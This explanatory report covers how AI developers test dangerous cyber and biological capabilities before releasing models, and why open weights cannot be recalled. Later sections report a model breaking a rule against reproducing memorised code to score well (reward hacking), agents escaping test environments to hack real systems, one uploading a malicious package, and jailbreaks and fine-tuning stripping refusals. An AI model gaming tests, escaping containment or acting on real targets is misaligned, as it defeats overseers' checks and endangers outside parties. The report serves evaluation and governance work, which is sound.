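# Deciding whether to release AI models with dangerous capabilities: testing, published risk assessments and withdrawal of weights

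## What releasing a model means and what can be undone

Releasing an AI model means giving people outside the company that built it a way to use it. The company can run the model on its own computers and answer requests over the internet, or it can publish the model itself for anyone to download. Most models raise no special concern either way. A few can do things that some people could use to cause harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or guiding laboratory work on pathogens. Developers now test such models before release, publish part of what they find, and sometimes limit who gets access. How much they need to know before a release depends on how much of it they could undo.

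### Weights, and who holds them

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output using a very long list of numbers called weights. Setting the weights by training on a huge number of examples is expensive, but copying them is cheap. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and can also change it with a little more training, called fine-tuning. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, found in 2024 that fine-tuning typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new model.

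Users of a hosted model send text through a website or programming interface and get text back, without access to the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the weights are the part that matters for misuse. "Open-source" is usually the wrong term for such a model because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, many "open" releases leave out the training data and code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it.

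| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The developer, or a cloud company working with it | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power |
| Who can see how people use it | The developer | By default, only the user and any company that rents out the computers |
| Which safeguards apply | Trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, account checks | Trained refusals, until someone trains them away |
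| What the developer can change later | Filters, usage limits, the model itself | Nothing in existing copies, though it can offer a new version |
| How the developer can end access | Close an account, or shut the model down | Stop further downloads |

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, and only some of them are part of the weights that people download. Filters are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. A developer can publish them alongside the weights, and they help against accidents and unskilled misuse, but anyone can easily disable them, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Refusals are trained into the weights, so every copy starts out with them, but the institute reports that a few dozen training examples and a few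 minutes are enough to undo current methods. When OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, it called the accompanying document a model card instead of its usual system card, because other people would build and maintain the systems around the models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns those people that they may have to add protections to match the ones in OpenAI's products.

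Hosted and open-weight models differ a little less sharply than the table implies. People get around the refusals of hosted models too, with carefully worded prompts or through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. Weights can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days (Solaiman, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023). The largest open-weight models, meanwhile, need data-centre hardware that few people own. Companies that rent out this hardware could help control how the models are used, which is why the NTIA thought that takedown requests would work better against large models.

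### Withdrawal and recall

Withdrawing a model means stopping any further supply of it, while recalling it means trying to take back or disable the copies that people already have. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act makes the same distinction for AI systems. Withdrawal covers measures to keep a system in the supply chain off the market, and recall covers returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use.

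Switching off a hosted model ends both new and existing access. The developer of an open-weight model can ask download sites to remove the weights. Together they can stop further access, but nobody can revoke copies already downloaded (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*). Fixes are also harder to deliver, because the host of a closed model can roll one out to every user, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

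Withdrawing a model can still limit its use. The UK AI Security Institute expects that halting downloads will slow the model's spread, and suggests that developers replace it with a safer version so that people lose interest in the old one. Neither measure takes the weights away from someone who already has them and wants to keep them.

A developer can release a hosted model's weights later if all goes well, but it cannot take them back if things then go badly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional" and treats this as one of the defining features of the problem. This irreversibility is also the main argument for staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps, for example from vetted security teams to the public and only then to open weights.

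### The steps from test to withdrawal

The decision to release a model comes after testing it, assessing its risks and publishing the assessment, and before monitoring it and, if necessary, withdrawing it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a detailed version of this process. It is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it first tests the model, by methods that may include question sets, practical tasks, attacks on the safeguards, and trials of how much the model helps people. It then uses the test scores to estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Before the model goes on the market, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report with its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and at least five random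 samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public usually sees a system card, which describes the tests, their results and their limits.

The company may go ahead only if it has judged the risk acceptable, with a margin for errors such as under-elicitation, where the testers did not try hard enough to bring out everything the model can do. The code also calls for measurable risk levels that the company has defined in advance, mostly in terms of what models can do. Developers call such a level of dangerous ability a capability threshold, and they promise extra safeguards or no release for a model that reaches it. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing the threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because a host's filters and account checks reduce some of the risk and don't apply to a downloaded model.

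After release, the developer monitors the model. If the risk stops being acceptable, or looks likely to, the developer must take appropriate measures, which under the code include restricting, withdrawing and recalling the model. Monitoring and these measures are partly effective for a hosted model, because the developer can see misuse and act on it. With open weights, the developer can monitor only indirect signs, such as known malware, public forums and modified versions that people post online, and withdrawing the model prevents only future downloads. The developer therefore has to rely almost entirely on what it learned before release.

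### Uplift and its baseline

What the developer most needs to learn is the model's uplift: how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools that person would otherwise have. As a difference,

U = P(success with the model) − P(success with ordinary tools)

where both probabilities refer to the same kind of person, the same task and the same amount of time. Ordinary tools might be a search engine, textbooks and existing software. Researchers also express uplift as a ratio,

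R = P(success with the model) ÷ P(success with ordinary tools)

and it follows that U = (R − 1) × P(success with ordinary tools). A ratio therefore tells a reader very little until the baseline is known.

If a developer reports that its model makes people "five times" as likely to succeed, U still depends on how likely they were to succeed without it. If one person in a thousand would have succeeded, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and U is 0.4 percentage points. If one person in five would have succeeded, it rises from 20% to 100%, and U is 80 points. If a thousand people try, the model produces four extra successes in the first case and eight hundred in the second.

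The difference doesn't show the starting probability. A rise of four percentage points could take people from 1% to 5%, which makes a nearly hopeless task feasible for some of them, or from 90% to 94%, which helps people who barely needed help. These numbers also don't measure the size of the harm. Four extra successes at starting an epidemic would be far worse than eight hundred at defacing websites. A useful result includes both probabilities, who the people were and what they were trying to do.

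The choice of baseline also matters. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI and estimates how much AI changes each part of an attack. Its companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), reports the totals as ratios of average risk with AI to average risk at that baseline. This is suitable for estimating what AI as a whole adds to cybercrime, but a developer about to publish one more model needs to estimate what that model adds to those attackers can already use.

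### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what available models and tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk without open models and the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. They applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though this does not make them wrong.

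Under the NTIA's test, a risk counts as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights that are already public.

A model's marginal risk can be much smaller than its uplift. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of completing some harmful task with ordinary tools, 4% with the best model already available for download, and 5% with a new one. The new model's uplift is four percentage points, but the marginal risk of releasing it is only one. OpenAI reasoned this way about its 2025 open-weight models. It fine-tuned the larger one for biological tasks, as an attacker might, and found that on most of the tests at least one existing open model scored nearly as high without such training. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models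 could do in biology.

This reasoning is sound for a single release but can mislead over a series. If five developers each add one percentage point to the novice's 1%, each can truthfully report a marginal risk of one point, even though the total has risen to 6%. Tse and colleagues warn of this build-up and advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. The baseline can rise quickly. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The NTIA favours the marginal approach, but adds that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. It also notes that most research examines models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

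### From GPT-2 to the current frameworks

Both staged release and the marginal argument go back to GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company withheld the full model and published a much smaller one because it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. In May it released a version with 345 million weights, partly because it believed many others could already build something similar, and gave the larger versions to selected research partners. It released the full model in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceding that it could not be aware of every threat. The staged release could not show whether the delay had prevented harm or there had been little harm to prevent. Over the following years companies turned such one-off judgements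 into written policies. By November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to a controlled group of users because of its hacking ability, and a week later OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.4-Cyber. At the time, Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* drew a parallel with GPT-2.

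### Why cyberattacks and biological weapons

In 2019 the worry was fake text. Cyberattacks and biological weapons now dominate release decisions because a small group could do very great harm with either. Lack of skill is part of what holds such groups back, and a capable model supplies expert help. These are also the two areas in which OpenAI trained its open-weight model to behave as an attacker would want, with chemical weapons grouped under biology.

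Defenders can respond faster to cyberattacks than to biological threats. A model that finds a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can often issue a patch within days, though it protects only the people who install it. Kapoor and colleagues thought in early 2024 that defenders would keep the advantage because they have better access to their own systems, and rated the marginal risk of open models for finding such flaws as low. That rating predates models like Mythos, but developers still give security teams early access because a few weeks' head start lets them patch flaws before attackers get the same tool. A head start of that length helps very little against biological threats. The first Covid-19 vaccines, made at record speed, reached the public about eleven months after scientists had published the virus's genome, and stockpiles, laboratories and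 disease surveillance take years to build.

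## How cyber capability is tested before release

A cyberattack usually takes several steps. The attacker finds a flaw in some software and writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. The attacker uses the exploit to get into a network, then moves from machine to machine until they find something worth stealing or breaking. No single test covers all of these steps, so testers give a model parts of the job, from short exercises with a known answer to days of open-ended work. The realistic tests tend to cost more and yield fewer results.

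GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, is a useful example because many groups have tested it. They include Z.ai itself, CAISI (the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation), Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, the security firm Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Their results differ widely, mostly for reasons that have little to do with the model.

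### Finding known flaws

CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks, each based on a real software flaw that developers have already repaired. The model gets the source code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw. It must write an input that triggers the flaw, typically crashing the program. An automatic check tests whether the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one. The tasks correspond to the stage of a real attack when someone has heard that a flaw exists and wants to trigger it.

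Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model solved 84.5% of these tasks, compared with 77.2% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The model had one try at each task and no time limit, and Z.ai does not report the cost. The card calls the result "vulnerability discovery", which is too generous because the task description already tells the model what to look for. noze's commentary on the announcement, *GLM-5.3* (2026), also warns that the benchmark does not measure finding a vulnerability.

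### Building working exploits

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 test whether a model that can make a program crash can also take control of it, which is much harder.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets V8's source code with the flaw still in it, and a grading tool to which it can submit attempts. The grader runs each attempt several times with the computer's memory laid out differently, so an exploit that depends on one particular layout fails. It checks for 16 separate abilities, which *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a study of how to draw more exploitation ability out of models, lists in five tiers:

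| Tier | What the model has managed to do | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | Reach the faulty code | 2 |
| T4 | Trigger the flaw | 3 |
| T3 | Read and change memory inside V8's own protective boundary | 4 |
| T2 | Read and change memory beyond that boundary | 5 |
| T1 | Take over what the program does next | 2 |

A model can score 56% on this ladder without building a single exploit that runs an attacker's code, because reaching T3 on every task earns 9 of the 16 points. Z.ai reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3, so the percentage alone is not enough to tell whether the model built any such exploit.

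Japan's AI Safety Institute ran the same benchmark. GLM-5.3 reached T1 on eight of the 41 flaws, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. All 41 tasks took about 74 hours of running time and cost an estimated $679, or roughly $17 each.

The other benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), gives no partial credit. It contains 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The model gets the source code, the finished program, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it. It succeeds if it runs code with privileges it should not have, which it proves by fetching a secret value it could not otherwise reach. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the model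 used the intended flaw rather than an easier one, and did not copy a published exploit.

Given two hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, with the software's standard defences switched off. Switching the defences on cut the success rates substantially, though not to zero. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average, or about $31,000 for the full set.

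Z.ai ran 869 of the exploit tasks. With two hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 105 (12%) and GLM-5.2 solved 29. With six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 130 (15%), GLM-5.2 solved 39, and the best closed model in Z.ai's comparison solved 293. GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many exploit tasks as GLM-5.2 but scored only seven percentage points higher on CyberGym.

Z.ai built both versions on the same base model and attributes the whole improvement to later training. It says cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up that training. A developer that tests only when it has a new base model would have missed the improvement.

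### Attacking simulated networks

An exploit may get an attacker onto one machine. To test what a model can do from there, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network with several machines, user accounts and defences. The model gets a starting point and a goal, and has to work out the steps in between.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a difficult cyber range, a simulated network called Zero Energy, in December 2026. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with a security company and did not deliberately include an attack route through it. The model started on a machine with ordinary security tools and no login details for the company's systems. It succeeded if it obtained the credentials that control the research department's Windows computers.

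OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. A small criminal group could afford either.

GLM-5.3 is weaker at this kind of work. Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios modelled on real incidents, each requiring a series of dependent steps, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and that GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test. Counting a scenario as complete after one success is reasonable when an attacker can keep trying, but less so when a failed attempt would alert the network's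 defenders.

Long attacks also seem to separate models more than short exercises do. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a leading closed model released four months earlier, but on ranges, which require combining skills, it only matched one released seven months earlier. The narrow tasks come from a suite of 95, at four levels of difficulty, that covers skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A developer that ran only narrow tasks would probably underestimate how far apart two models are.

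### Open-ended sessions led by experts

The most realistic tests have no answer key. Experts choose real, current software, give the model a broad goal, such as finding a serious flaw that nobody has reported, and may steer it as it works. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the firm's suite of this kind as open-ended vulnerability research on real targets. The suite ranks above the firm's multi-stage scenarios and short technical tasks. GLM-5.2 did best on the short tasks.

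A finding here counts as a success only once an expert has confirmed it, which takes time. In the CyberGym study, AI agents looking for new flaws produced 759 crashes. Manual review of these crashes confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to noze. Newer models may waste less of reviewers' time, but expert labour is still a large part of the cost, so such sessions are few.

They represent the case that most worries security agencies, in which a skilled attacker uses a model as an assistant. They are also hard to score. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software through Project Glasswing, the early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview. This is strong evidence that the model is useful, but it does not measure uplift because there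 is no baseline. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the models worked alone, and AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

### Why testers disagree about GLM-5.3

Three organisations ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and one of them did so twice.

| Tester | Average score (out of 16) | How the tester counted |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, original set-up | 0.61 | One try per task |
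| Japan's AI Safety Institute, corrected set-up | 8.34 | One try per task |
| Z.ai | 8.70 | Abilities pooled over three revisions of each task |
| CAISI | about 9.8 | Best of three tries |

GLM-5.3's score rose from 0.61 to 8.34 because of changes to the harness, the software that gives the model its task, passes on the output of its tools and keeps track of the conversation. On the original set-up, GLM-5.3 did worse than GLM-5.2, which had scored 2.80. The institute found from the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the grader on 32 of the 41 tasks. It then changed three settings, which controlled whether the model had access to its earlier reasoning and whether its reasoning mode was explicitly on. After that, every task received a score. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it can't tell which one mattered.

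This is under-elicitation, and the institute noticed it only because the result was implausible. If GLM-5.3 had scored 4 instead of 0.61, the institute would have had much less reason to check and might have reported a modest improvement over GLM-5.2. According to 日本時事新聞, the institute warns that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that an open-weight model lacks it, since attackers can freely change the tools, the prompts and the number of tries. ExploitBench instructs the model not to give up, which is meant to limit one form of the problem.

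Extra tries account for some of the remaining differences. If a model succeeds on a given task one time in five, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The single-try figure is better for estimating what an attack would cost, and the best-of-three figure is better for judging whether a patient attacker could succeed.

Time limits have a similar effect. On ExploitGym, Z.ai adjusted the time each model spent generating text to a standard speed for that model, so its two-hour limit is not two hours of clock time. In Wang and colleagues' original results, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, fewer than the 15 solved by the older Opus 4.6, but it stopped after an average of 14 of the 120 minutes allowed. Whatever made it stop, its score is poor evidence of what it could do if it kept going.

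Testers also count different things. Anthropic's figure for GLM-5.3, as reported by AsiaOne, is 12%, while CAISI's is 9.8 out of 16 (61%). They differ because Anthropic counted only working attacks, whereas the ExploitBench scoring behind CAISI's figure gives credit for each step towards one. Publishing the steps separately avoids much of this confusion. CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, shows the number of tasks on which each model reached each milestone. Its overall score for Kimi K3, 32%, is almost identical to the 32.2% on Z.ai's card, so two testers can agree closely when nothing goes wrong in testing.

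The groups' numbers vary, but they broadly agree on how GLM-5.3 compares with other models. In an assessment published on 17 September 2026, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks to date and put it about four months behind the leading US systems. Irregular also found it to be the strongest open-weight model it had tested, though weaker than the best closed models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see a cheaper rival, but its findings are similar.

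### Fifty exploits against fifty-six

The comparison that attracted the most attention comes from Anthropic's study, in which GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, so it matters whether the two models are really equally capable.

The success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%, a gap of about 1.5 percentage points. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

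√(0.122 × 0.878 ÷ 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 ÷ 410) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 4.6 points. So the data fit anything from a lead of 3 points for GLM-5.3 to a lead of 6 points for Mythos Preview.

The attempts were not independent, however, because the models tried the same flaws repeatedly. Some flaws are easy to exploit and others nearly impossible, so a model that succeeds once on a flaw will probably succeed again, and the tenth attempt adds much less information than the first. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin of error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of attempts per flaw and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same flaw, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose the 410 attempts were ten tries at each of 41 flaws, and ρ was 0.5. The multiplier would be √5.5, or about 2.3, and the margin would grow from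 4.6 points to nearly 11.

That is somewhat too pessimistic if both models faced the same flaws, because an easy flaw raises both scores, so its effect on the gap between them partly cancels out. Comparing the models flaw by flaw would recover some precision. Adding new flaws would help more than making more attempts on the old ones.

ExploitGym, which covers many more software vulnerabilities, offers a rough cross-check. Mythos Preview solved 17.5% of its tasks in two hours and GLM-5.3 solved 12.1%, a gap of 5.4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.3. This isn't a clean comparison either, because the two runs used slightly different task sets and different time rules, but it suggests that Mythos Preview was still somewhat ahead. It is fair to read Anthropic's result as showing that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview, but 410 attempts are too few to show that the two are equal.

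The larger difference between the models was in their safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular did not need such techniques in its tests because GLM-5.3 refused none of the attack tasks.

### Memorised answers and broken rules

Most of these benchmarks use publicly known flaws, which may have appeared in a model's training data. To study this problem, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs, asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and reviewed transcripts of successful runs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorized code had helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can find the planted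 flaw by looking for what has changed. Sometimes the memorized code provided an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already worked out.

That was not cheating, since the instructions did not forbid it. In a separate test, Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and reached correct answers that way. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the result a test rewards while breaking the rules that make the result meaningful.

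To prevent cheating on its own tests, Z.ai had let the model reach only a few approved websites and, for CyberGym, had removed the code's version history. These measures stop a model from looking up answers, but it may still have memorized them. The agent that reviews ExploitGym attempts can catch a copied exploit, but the use of partly memorized hints is much harder to detect.

How much this inflates the measured danger depends on the threat. Against an organisation that has not installed last year's patches, a remembered exploit works as well as a new one. Memory is far less useful for finding unknown flaws, so a score based on public flaws will overstate the model's ability to find them. Testers can partly separate memory from skill by using flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, but there are few of these, and fewer with each new model.

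### Benchmarks that models outgrow

CyberGym no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. The eight models on Z.ai's card all score between 77% and 85%, while their ExploitGym results, where Z.ai gives them, range from 26 to 293 tasks. A developer that reported only CyberGym could truthfully say that its new model barely differs from competing models.

Harder tests can go out of date just as fast. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the Zero Energy range every time, and the next models AISI reported on never failed. That jump shows that something changed between generations, but the range can't be used to rank later models, because the newest may be far more capable than it requires.

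Published assessments go out of date in the same way. On 2 October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this finding on GLM-5.2, although Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 seven weeks earlier. By the end of the month, the institute had tested the newer model and found that it outscored Claude Opus 4.8, one of the closed models in the earlier comparison.

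### From an exploit to a completed attack

A high exploit score covers only part of an attack. ExploitBench runs V8 on its own, but a real browser has further barriers around it, so an attacker who controls V8 does not yet control the computer. Ordinary networks also have people watching them, while Zero Energy had no security team to respond to alarms. Its machines ran automatic protection, but AISI had turned off one of Windows' own defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network also had no cloud services, which is unusual for a modern organisation.

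Other features of the test make the models look weaker than they might be in practice. The models had no human help, and AISI expects that larger budgets or better supporting software could improve the results. A real attacker can also do damage without taking over a whole network, and can pick the least protected of many targets, while a test fixes the target in advance. So it's hard to say whether Zero Energy overstates or understates the risk to an ordinary company. It does establish that an attacker's lack of expertise in this type of attack no longer protects a network if the attacker has access to these models with their safeguards removed.

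### What defenders gain from the same ability

Security teams also write exploits to find out how serious a flaw is, decide which patches to install first and check that a repair works. Wang and colleagues therefore call exploitation inherently dual-use. Project Glasswing found its 10,000 vulnerabilities using the same ability that made Anthropic restrict the model. Z.ai launched a service that scans software for flaws when it announced GLM-5.3.

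Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests that organisations could give a flaw in software they run higher priority for repair if a model has managed to exploit it in testing. The institute has not yet tested whether this improves their choices about what to repair first.

None of the benchmarks can show whether attackers or defenders gain more from a model, because that also depends on how quickly defenders get the model and patch the vulnerabilities it finds. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to estimate this separately.

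### Tests that reached real systems

In a good test of hacking ability, testers ask a capable model, often with its safeguards off, to break into computer systems. In the summer of 2026, models reached real targets during several such tests.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models and training data. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes this as one of a series of cases, at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, in which agents escaped from tests and hacked outside systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach because safeguards on leading US models prevented them from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

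Testers commonly confine a model with software that limits which files and networks it can reach. Some ExploitGym tasks require the model to break out of this kind of confinement. If a model might be able to pass those tasks, its testers can't rely on similar software to contain it. They need a barrier that the model can't get past through persuasion or code, and the simplest is a separate set of machines with no internet connection.

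Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so they did not have to escape the test environment. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on with their tasks, which Anthropic judged reckless and misaligned. It found no attempt to conceal anything in these four cases.

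Telling a model that its targets are simulated offers no protection. If the statement is false, it may do harm by giving the model a reason to ignore evidence that should make it stop. Testers need to check the isolation by trying to reach the internet from inside before each run, and by cutting the test off automatically if any traffic gets out. Even careful testers often make configuration errors. AISI found one in Zero Energy, where a faulty router setting let the models pose as machines inside the network. Nothing escaped, but the models had an easier start than AISI intended.

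In one of Anthropic's four cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where people unconnected with the test could have installed it. Models often need to install tools during a test, so testers commonly let them reach public repositories, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Such access is safe only if the model can download packages but not upload them. A tester can copy the necessary packages beforehand onto a server inside the isolated network, so that the model can install them but has nowhere to upload anything.

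## How biological uplift is tested before release

Testers can check whether a model can break into a network by building one and letting the model attack it, but a fully realistic trial for biological weapons would mean helping someone make one. Instead, they test parts of the process, on paper or with harmless material. Tests that come closer to a real attack generally cost more.

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
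|---|---|---|
| Expert question sets | Whether the model knows what a specialist knows | Whether a user would ask the right question or could act on the answer |
| Agent tasks | Whether the model can do the computer-based part of the work itself | Most physical work, equipment and materials |
| Expert red-teaming | What specialists can get out of the model in open-ended sessions | A comparison group, and what a novice would get |
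| Planning trials | Whether people write better plans with a model than without one | Whether the plans would work |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people complete more laboratory work with a model | Acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory, and working with anything dangerous |

No test on the ladder measures intent, meaning how many people want to cause such harm and how long they would keep trying.

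### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, which focus on working out why an experiment has failed. Some questions include images, and the model must select all the correct answers. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed the test, focused on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses and left out overtly hazardous material. Human specialists have also answered the questions, so the models' scores can be compared with theirs.

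SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, and compared them with leading hosted and open-weight models. The later version scored 52.0% on the virology test, the highest score SecureBio had recorded, and beat every specialist who had taken that test. It also scored 56.2% on a test of common molecular biology methods, 64.7% on a test about especially worrying human pathogens, and 53.2% on World-Class Bio, a set of 96 open questions that only a handful of specialists in the world could answer. The only person to beat it on any of the four sets had answered two questions. Specialists often answer only part of a set, so these comparisons with them are rough.

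SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the next model, which OpenAI released to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio again tested with the filters off. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the virology test, 60% on molecular biology and 68% on World-Class Bio, a record on all three. The report puts the gain on World-Class Bio at about nine points over GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. SecureBio's April figure for GPT-5.5 was 53.2%, which would make the gain nearly 15 points. A different version or set-up of GPT-5.5 could explain the discrepancy. Small differences between models on these tests deserve little weight.

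Refusals make the rankings even less certain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the human pathogen questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but those may have been the easier ones.

### Tasks for agents

In an agent test, the model does the work itself rather than advising a person who does it. It uses tools such as a programming environment, a web browser or specialised biology software.

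*ABC-Bench* (2026) contains three tasks of this kind: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, designing fragments that get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, and writing code for a liquid-handling robot. Leading models match or exceed human experts on the benchmark. In one physical test, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote a procedure that a robot used to assemble DNA successfully. This is only one procedure, but it suggests that a robot could replace some of the hands-on skill that a novice lacks.

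GPT-5.5's agent results were less conclusive than its question scores. It beat the median expert on all three ABC-Bench tasks but set no records, and it sometimes failed because of simple coding errors such as wrong indentation. It partly or completely refused 23% of the attempts at evading supplier checks. On ABLE, a set of nine protein-design tasks with possible harmful uses, it refused most attempts at most of the tasks.

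SecureBio could score a refusal as zero or exclude it. Scoring it as zero makes the model look less able than it is, and excluding it may leave too few attempts to judge. It was also hard to reliably tell refusals from answers, because the model would often state a refusal and then carry on, sometimes giving an answer that met many of the requirements. On one ABLE task, it refused in every run and still earned points.

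For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also had a "railfree" version, which has no filters and has not learned to refuse. This version set a record at evading supplier checks. It reliably found a method that got past one commercial screening system in most attempts, though the method was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. The version meant for launch refused the same task, so testing only that version would not have revealed the ability. On ABLE, SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was the best model on every task it would attempt, but it refused the highest-level planning.

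GPT-5.6 Sol also rebuilt published biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them, recovering 82% of the original performance on average. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that some developers of specialised biology models withhold details to prevent misuse, which protects less if an agent can rebuild the tool from public information.

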